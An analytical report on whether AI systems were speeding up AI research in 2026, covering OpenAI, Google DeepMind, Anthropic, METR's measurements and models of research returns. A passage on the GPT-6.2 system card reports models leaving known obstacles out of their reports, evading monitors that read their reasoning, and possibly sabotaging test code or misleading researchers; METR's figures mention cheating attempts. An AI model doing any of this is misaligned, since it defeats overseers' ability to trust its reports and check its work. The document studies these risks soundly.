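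Fortune (2026) contrasted Altman's view with Kurzweil's, which it described as an unmistakable break that makes progress impossible to predict. That description is closer to Vinge's view, since Kurzweil's curve is smooth. Altman combined Kurzweil's curve with Good's mechanism and kept a version of Good's condition that the machine be docile. He planned to solve alignment first, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

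### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

OpenAI announced target dates for automating AI research on a livestream in October 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. By March 2026, the automated researcher was the company's "North Star", according to Heaven (2026) in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The project combined OpenAI's work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

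OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher should work under human supervision to "further progress on deep learning and alignment", which would make iterative improvements possible. Unlike the intern's definition, the researcher's doesn't specify a task length, and it also gives no amount of progress or human standard for comparison.

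On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Much of the data it published was about its staff's use of agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June the agents had still logged less work than the humans. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Agents wrote code, ran experiments and took over some troubleshooting, but they rarely did high-level planning.

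eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails still logs a full workday.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Nearly two thirds of these longer tasks still failed or needed human help a month after OpenAI had declared its intern ready.

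The rates also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 per cent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 per cent |
| Launching training runs | 35 per cent |
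| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 per cent |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25 per cent |

The goal was for tasks lasting a few days, but these success rates cover tasks of up to eight hours. If a three-day task consisted of three consecutive day-long pieces, and an agent had a 35 per cent chance of completing each, it would finish about 4 per cent of such tasks. This is only an illustration, because real tasks do not divide so neatly and agents can correct earlier mistakes. OpenAI's definition requires only that the system "can" do such tasks. It sets no minimum success rate, so a system that succeeded once in twenty attempts would arguably qualify. Gear Live (2026) advised readers to treat the announcement as they would any company "grading its own homework".

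Part of the improvement may come from the choice of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures overstate the models' progress if researchers had learned which tasks suit agents, but understate it if they had started to hand over harder ones.

### Self-improvement as a risk level

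OpenAI also treats self-improvement as a danger. Its Preparedness Framework lists capabilities that could cause severe harm and sets levels at which the company must take precautions. In the version of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. The wording sets a fairly specific test:

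- "Impact" refers to the effect on researchers' work, so a good benchmark score is only indirect evidence.
- "Every OpenAI researcher" means that a large benefit to a few enthusiasts is not enough.
- A "mid-career research engineer" can build and run experiments competently, while somebody else usually decides which questions to study.
- The "2024 baseline" is what the researchers could do with the tools of that year, which already included AI coding assistants.

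The "Critical" level is recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research and development. A model reaches this level by meeting either an early indicator, which is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist, or a late one, which is a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The framework gives the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model as an example of such an improvement and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. The faster pace must last for several months.

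If four weeks is one fifth of the earlier time, a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A year at the new pace would bring 13 generations instead of 2.6. That would be a large change, but if every generation took four weeks and brought the same proportional gain, growth would still be exponential, unlike in Yudkowsky's halving series. The early sign is closer to Good's argument, whose third step requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

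In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), METR concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach Critical. METR also tried to estimate the length of task that the model could complete half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours if attempts at cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, but METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

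According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, for a smaller model called Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a brief prompt was enough for Sol to find the training settings, choose the processors and run the script. Because Luna was the smaller model, this did not produce a more capable successor that could carry out the next round of training.

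### GPT-6.2 Astra and the "High" rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers the abilities and risks of two new models and gives AI self-improvement a separate section. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement, the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol falls below the High threshold, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports.

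Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of five evaluations. OpenAI assigns the first two to an initial stage and the other three to a secondary stage.

| Evaluation | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that is faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
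| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on a given task, with a fixed budget of time and computing |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data and predict examples it has not seen |

The evaluations suit the threshold in one respect, since they test work that a research engineer does. They cover the part of AI research that computers can score most easily. None of them tests whether the model can choose a research question or plan the next large model. They also do not measure the model's impact on OpenAI's researchers, which is what the threshold is about.

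Mowshowitz called the improvement on NanoGPT "a huge jump" and wanted OpenAI to be more curious about the scores that had fallen. He thought there were too few tests to give a great picture, but that they were good enough when combined with the company's internal experience of the model.

Infobae reports that in a small survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. The question closely follows the wording of the High threshold, so the result is more direct evidence than the five tests. But the survey covers only the preferences of the company's own staff, who may prefer a model because it answers at once and needs no training, even if an engineer would contribute more over a year.

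In another survey question, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team. If this means that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, each person's agents contribute roughly as much as two thirds of an additional colleague. This benefit is of the same order as the one the threshold describes, though the question was hypothetical.

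The staff gave people nearly all the credit for ideas. Infobae reports that researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, attributed every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. This is consistent with a model that has reached the engineering level that defines High but remains well below the research-scientist level that defines Critical.

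The card also describes how a model that helps with research could do harm by changing the code that tests other models, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate damage, but weaken the safety measures for later models. Before people can trust a successor, they therefore have to trust the system that helps them build and test it.

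OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

### What Google announced and what it measured

Google's managers describe a similar process but have given no dates for it. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said in a podcast published on 16 September 2026 that AI systems were becoming more useful for developing other AI systems. According to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, he pointed to new versions of Gemini released within weeks of one another. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release more often by making each improvement smaller.

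In October Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at a round table on Gemini 4 Argon that the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement because Gemini models were already helping to create the next version. That same week, in a report on Argon's safety, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of such acceleration as low for now. Another Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), compared the two statements.

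DeepMind based its assessment on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and on internal measurements. AI had written more than 75 per cent of its production code. Agents handled 11.9 per cent of code changes from start to finish in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April, but people still had to edit the rest. Argon solved only about half of the problems in an internal test. People remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

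DeepMind also tracked an index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 per cent increase in pace was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI.

Brin and the safety report could both be right. If progress is limited mainly by how quickly people review the code and interpret experiments, Gemini can write most of its successor's code without shortening the whole project much. The test also does not rule out acceleration, because six months of data may be too little to distinguish a real 30 per cent increase from chance.

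At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, made a stronger claim when he told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Only six weeks earlier, DeepMind had attributed the results of Argon, one of those models, to investment and computing power. Later models may have benefited more from AI, but *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), from the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, observes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect.

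According to GoogleWatchBlog's German account of his statements, *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), models in parts of the research pipeline test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results. AI agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and Google wants that share to grow. However, no automatic process produces the next version of Gemini.

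DeepMind's researchers have also tried to address how slow experiments are. Playtech.ro describes Dream-RSI, a system that builds simulators from the records of agents' earlier searches. An agent can then try thousands of search strategies without repeating the original experiments. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy, so a strategy that succeeds there still has to be tested on the real problem.

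### Anthropic and the report on the secret race

In June 2026, Anthropic published an account of its position, *When AI builds itself*. It estimated that, if current trends hold, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. That would be the next step up from OpenAI's intern, which was supposed to handle tasks of a few days. But the estimate extrapolates a trend and does not by itself commit Anthropic to building such systems.

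Much of the work at these companies remains secret. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on 14 October, described a report on how AI companies were trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. This was probably the report that Gladstone AI, an American consultancy on AI risk, published that week. According to the Russian article on Google, specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone that full recursive self-improvement would begin in three to twelve months, and might begin sooner without government intervention.

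If the specialists were right, full recursive self-improvement would begin between January and October 2027, at least five months before OpenAI's date for an automated researcher. Specialists know things that outsiders do not, but they can mistake rapid progress on their own part of the problem for progress on all of it. The forecast also needs an agreed definition of "full". By October 2026, Google's managers were using "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which people edited most of the code changes.

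### Whether this is a research agenda

A research programme has stated goals, staff, money, measured quantities, and results that would count as failure. A company can predict self-improvement for years without having such a programme. Vinge's 1993 proposals lacked the staff and money.

OpenAI states its goals most clearly, because both of its milestones have dates, but it also limits them. In September it said it did not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and in November that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". Its stated aim is therefore an automated researcher under human supervision, which is narrower than Good's chain of machines. The two may be hard to distinguish in practice, because a system that makes steady progress in deep learning would be carrying out most of the steps in Good's loop, and the difference would be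 how much people still decided. Google DeepMind has no comparable public date, and Kavukcuoglu still describes general intelligence as its guiding ambition.

Both companies commit substantial resources. Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement and AI for science at Google DeepMind, wrote that the process speeds up when the post-training team starts to ask for access to Argon instead of raw chips. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. These figures are list prices, not OpenAI's own costs, but they suggest that the company devotes serious computing power to agents. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, though that sum covers far more than automated research.

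The programmes have produced plenty of measurements, but nearly all come from the companies running them, which benefit from the claim that their systems speed up their own development. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Alphabet's spending has worried investors about their returns. AI that helps produce better AI would be a good answer to that worry. It may also attract researchers and customers who want to work with the first company to build it.

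Some of these companies also ask for a slower pace, which seems hard to explain as product promotion. In a 2026 post, Pachocki said he strongly expected recursive self-improvement. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he recommended combining stronger safeguards with coordinated slowdowns where necessary. Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* quotes him as writing that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

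A warning is easy to issue and can advertise the power of the technology it warns about. Holding back a finished model is more persuasive because the company loses revenue. It shows that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, but not that AI has already accelerated research. The most credible evidence on acceleration comes from unflattering results, such as OpenAI's 25 per cent success rate on one kind of coding and DeepMind's failure to find a significant acceleration, because the companies have no obvious interest in inventing them. These results deserve more weight than Kavukcuoglu's claim, which is not backed by measurement.

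Both programmes are weakest in defining what would count as failure. OpenAI would have missed its first milestone if it had no plausible AI research intern by September 2026, but it set no success rate, and it chose the tasks and judged the result itself. DeepMind came closer to a proper test when it compared Gemini's progress before and after April, since the data could have shown an acceleration and did not. Its managers still described self-improvement as under way, and they did not say what result would change their minds.

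OpenAI could make the 2028 goal testable by publishing a set of research problems in advance, with a required success rate and outside judges. It could also apply the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng proposed to an earlier and a later automated researcher, and have outside judges compare the models they produced. If the later researcher did no better, the programme would have failed to improve its own ability to improve AI. At present, OpenAI's most exact description of success is the late sign of the Critical threshold, a fivefold speed sustained for months, which the company wrote to identify a danger.

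## Whether AI is now speeding up AI research

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of AI research keeps rising. Research that ran at five times its 2024 pace and stayed there would change the industry, but it would not be one. The pace keeps rising only if AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists express this balance as one number, the returns to research effort, or r.

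### The returns to research effort

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems doing research. The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

Take r = 2, and assume that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

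1. Doubling the total research doubles efficiency twice. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires the total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41.
2. The total grows by the same factor every time, so each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before.
3. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research that the AI systems do in a month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long as the one before.

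For any r, the factor in the last step is 2^(1/r − 1). The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 96 months | never |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | never |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | never |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | about 9 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | about 41 months |
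| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | about 30 months |

Progress slows down if r is below 1, even though machines do all the work. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the equation reaches infinity on a finite date, though real software would reach physical limits first. In Yudkowsky's halving series, r is infinite because no doubling needs more research than the one before.

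Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought took 1.2 as their central value, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4 the third doubling takes eight years, while at 3.6 infinitely many doublings fit into two and a half years. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program.

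Even with r = 1.2, progress accelerates fairly gently. Ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, take a little over six years, compared with ten at a constant pace. Davidson and Houlden still thought it about 60 per cent likely that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. They expected the switch from human to AI researchers to multiply the pace at the outset, before any feedback took effect.

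### When experiments need scarce computers

The calculation so far treats research as if it were only thinking. AI researchers also run experiments, which use the same kind of chips as the AI systems. If a company doubles its AI researchers but not its chips for experiments, each researcher has half as many chips on average.

A simple model of this gives labour and computing equal weight, so that research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing. Doubling labour alone then multiplies output by only 1.41. With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 1.78/1.41, or 1.26, times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 15 and 19, and there is no runaway. With r = 2, every doubling takes 12 months. Progress therefore accelerates in this model only if r exceeds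 2, rather than just 1.

However, better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a model of a given quality takes half as much computing to train, the same chips can train twice as many, so the supply of experiments doubles along with the supply of researchers. This restores the figures in the table. Better software helps much less if the informative experiments have to be as large as the newest models, because those use whatever computing is available.

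In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used about a decade of data on four AI companies to try to determine whether labour can replace computing. One version of their model implied that it readily can, but another, which accounted for the growing size of leading models, implied that it hardly can. They could not tell from the data which version was right. AI companies have hired people and bought chips at the same time for years, so there are few cases in which one grew without the other.

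### Code, tasks and overall pace

AI companies publish many figures about how much work their models do, but few of these figures measure the pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That share can rise without saving anyone time. If people go on writing 20,000 lines a month and agents add 80,000 lines of tests, the agents' share is 80 per cent, but the people do as much work as before.

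When AI agents replace human effort, the gain depends on how much of the job was coding. A researcher who spends 30 per cent of the week writing code, and hands 80 per cent of that to agents, saves 24 per cent of the week. If checking the agents' code took no time, the researcher could do about 1.3 times as much work.

Engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

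1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Making 80 per cent of the work ten times faster gives 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6.

An essay from earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI*, applies similar reasoning to a whole company. It estimates that engineering work is going about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and better algorithms require computing for experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms in turn account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If, for instance, algorithms improve 1.25 times as fast and account for 70 per cent of progress, overall progress is 1.175 times as fast. These weights are one person's guesses, but any reasonable choice would make the overall figure smaller than the engineering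 figure.

Speed on a single task is an even less direct measure of the pace of research. In *Anthropic Mythos Preview internal data*, Rhodes describes a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. The model must speed up code that trains a small neural network. A skilled engineer needs four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, made it about three times as fast on average, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made it 52 times as fast.

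Measured in doublings, the engineer's result is 2 and Mythos Preview's is 5.7, a large lead but smaller than the lead in the raw numbers. The test also starts from code with plenty of room for improvement, whereas specialists have already spent years working on a company's real training code. AlphaEvolve's best-known improvement to Gemini's code cut training time by 1 per cent.

### Anthropic's index of automated research

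Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research as a whole. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The company used its own models to rate the work, so errors in how they classified work as led by Claude would directly affect the result.

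If Claude had done that 26 per cent instantly and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only a factor of 1.35. Any larger effect has to come from the work that people still lead with Claude's assistance.

The writer Benjamin Todd extended the curve and concluded that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolation is uncertain because the index covers only six months, and because companies hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter may take much longer to automate than the first.

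Anthropic's own account supports that caution. The company found that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. The gap may be narrowing. According to gentic.news, Anthropic took points in real research sessions and compared the next step a person chose with one a model proposed. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, roughly what equal judgement would produce, and 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. However, picking a good next step is easier than deciding which project to start, and a poorly chosen project can waste months of well-executed work.

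### Trials and surveys of people who use AI

People who work with AI every day are not reliable judges of how much it helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR had sixteen experienced programmers work on real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster. METR also gave a few of the tasks to an AI agent, whose code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review.

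The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about the much more capable agents of late 2026. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the method had become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they did not want to risk having to work without AI. This left out the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose AI halves the time for five out of ten equally long tasks and has no effect on the others. It saves a quarter of the total time, but a programmer who withholds those five tasks will appear to save no time.

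Programmers had also begun to run several agents at once, so a trial that timed each task could record a slowdown even when the programmer saved time. For example, three one-hour tasks take three hours by hand. If three agents work on them in parallel and each takes two hours, the programmer finishes an hour earlier, although each task takes twice as long.

Surveys give larger numbers. METR's *Featured Research* page summarises one in which 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were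 around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing could have influenced the answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could do all of it.

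The estimate of 12 could still be honest if the researchers were thinking mainly of the tasks they do with AI. By Amdahl's law, making 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster doubles the company's overall pace.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR next tried to measure the pace of AI research across a whole company. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes much of the published text in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in algorithms, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and the cost of running agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

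Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from an index of benchmark results. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

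Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, the figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, to 1.9. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The interval is wide partly because a few new data points can change the estimate considerably.

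#### How much of it came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae reports METR's rough estimate as 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7.

METR was less certain that AI had caused the speedup than it was about the pace, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Ruling out one alternative does not establish AI as the cause, since a company can also speed up by hiring better researchers or having a good year for ideas. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own. This fits the index, in which Claude led about a quarter of the work.

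The published report cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, and he promised Anthropic's own report within weeks.

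METR does not accept payment for such assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. It also showed no sign of wanting this result. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report, includes METR's statement that a marked acceleration would be surprising, since diminishing returns and the dependence on computing meant that some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Most of the project's staff came to believe in the acceleration anyway, though they still disagreed about the evidence.

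#### Why the estimate could be wrong

METR listed reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration:

- Something other than AI may have contributed more than it thought.
- The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify.
- Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow.

The slow start could make the acceleration look much larger than it was. If the index rose by 10 points a year in the early period and by 19 afterwards, the measured acceleration would be 1.9 times. But if a normal early pace for a company in Anthropic's position would have been 12.5 points a year, the real acceleration would be only about 1.5 times, and part of the change would come from a smaller company catching up with its rivals.

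METR also said its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again, automating further tasks could speed up progress more, and the index had sometimes risen less than the models' practical effects.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. This part of the report bears most directly on r and on the bottleneck from experiments, but it is also among the least secure. METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

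### Anthropic's threshold and its stock-market filing

Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to take further precautions if AI dramatically accelerates AI research. The company's own descriptions of the speed-up came gradually closer to that threshold in the autumn of 2026. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which left open whether the pace had doubled.

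On 2 November, three days before METR's report, Anthropic amended its registration to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian article based on TechCrunch's, the company wrote that internal tests and projections for future models suggested it might soon reach the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* adds that none of its current models had been found to exceed it, and that the evaluation was continuing.

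CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the original version gave nearly a third of its 335 pages to risks, including recursive self-improvement. Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such a filing. In the amended version, Anthropic wrote that it had not identified significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might not do so in future. That statement is harder to dismiss as routine because it describes a past failure.

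According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration under way at the time. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read METR's November report but described it as her colleagues' work, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

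Her reading does not strictly contradict the filing, since the filing covers current models and the strongest evidence concerns unreleased ones. But a threshold that triggers precautions is of limited use if the company can tell only months later that it has been crossed. Anthropic also wrote that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new models without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

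### Evidence of a steady pace

Outside Anthropic, the signs of acceleration are weaker. Epoch AI's index for the industry rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, without a clear second acceleration. The two indexes can differ because Epoch's frontier follows the best score that any company has published, so a company catching up with the leader improves faster on its own index but barely raises the industry's. Epoch also had no access to the internal models that raised METR's estimate.

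AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of AI ability and finds a clear acceleration in several. The acceleration is apparently linked to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. People devised that method before AI systems could do much research, so an acceleration can happen without any help from AI. Epoch also warns that performance may not have improved at the same rate on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

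Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reached no firm conclusion. He thought Mythos might be the start of an acceleration, but it was only one data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in computing that Anthropic could not sustain. METR's later finding about training compute partly answers this objection.

Extrapolating from one or two data points is risky. *Over eight months of progress in two* works through a deliberately unlikely case in which the length of task that an AI system can complete keeps doubling every month after Mythos Preview. Seven doublings from 87 hours give 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work, and no published measurement is close to that.

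Ramez Naam judged in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks were flat. OpenAI's November figures suggest that its agents' success rates are rising, but the figures cover only tasks that its staff chose to delegate. A fixed set of tasks measures a model's ability better, though the tasks staff delegate are closer to what affects the pace of research.

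In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could produce research that specialists would accept. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

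Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge somebody else's answer to their question harshly. Still, the failure was in judgement rather than execution, as one would expect from Anthropic's own account. It is also compatible with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks. People can make faster progress than before by setting the questions and leaving the execution to agents, even while the agents remain poor at research on their own.

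### From a faster pace to a runaway

If METR is right, Anthropic's AI systems now substantially speed up the development of their successors. Mowshowitz reports that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a doubled pace of research is compatible with any value of r, including one too low for runaway improvement.

Extra research effort speeds up progress at once, whether or not the speed-up lasts. If a field has 10 units of research behind it and adds 1 unit a year, its total grows by 10 per cent in the first year. If AI doubles the effort to 2 units a year, the total grows by 20 per cent, so progress is twice as fast. After five years the total is 20, and adding 2 units is again only 10 per cent growth, even though AI is still doing as much work as when it began.

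To keep the faster pace, the improvements have to produce more research effort, and to accelerate further they have to produce it faster than the problems get harder. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed this condition in a July 2026 note for METR about a new model of whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. One year of data from one company cannot show whether the feedback is that strong. It would be much better evidence if the pace kept rising for several years while the supply of chips grew no faster than before.

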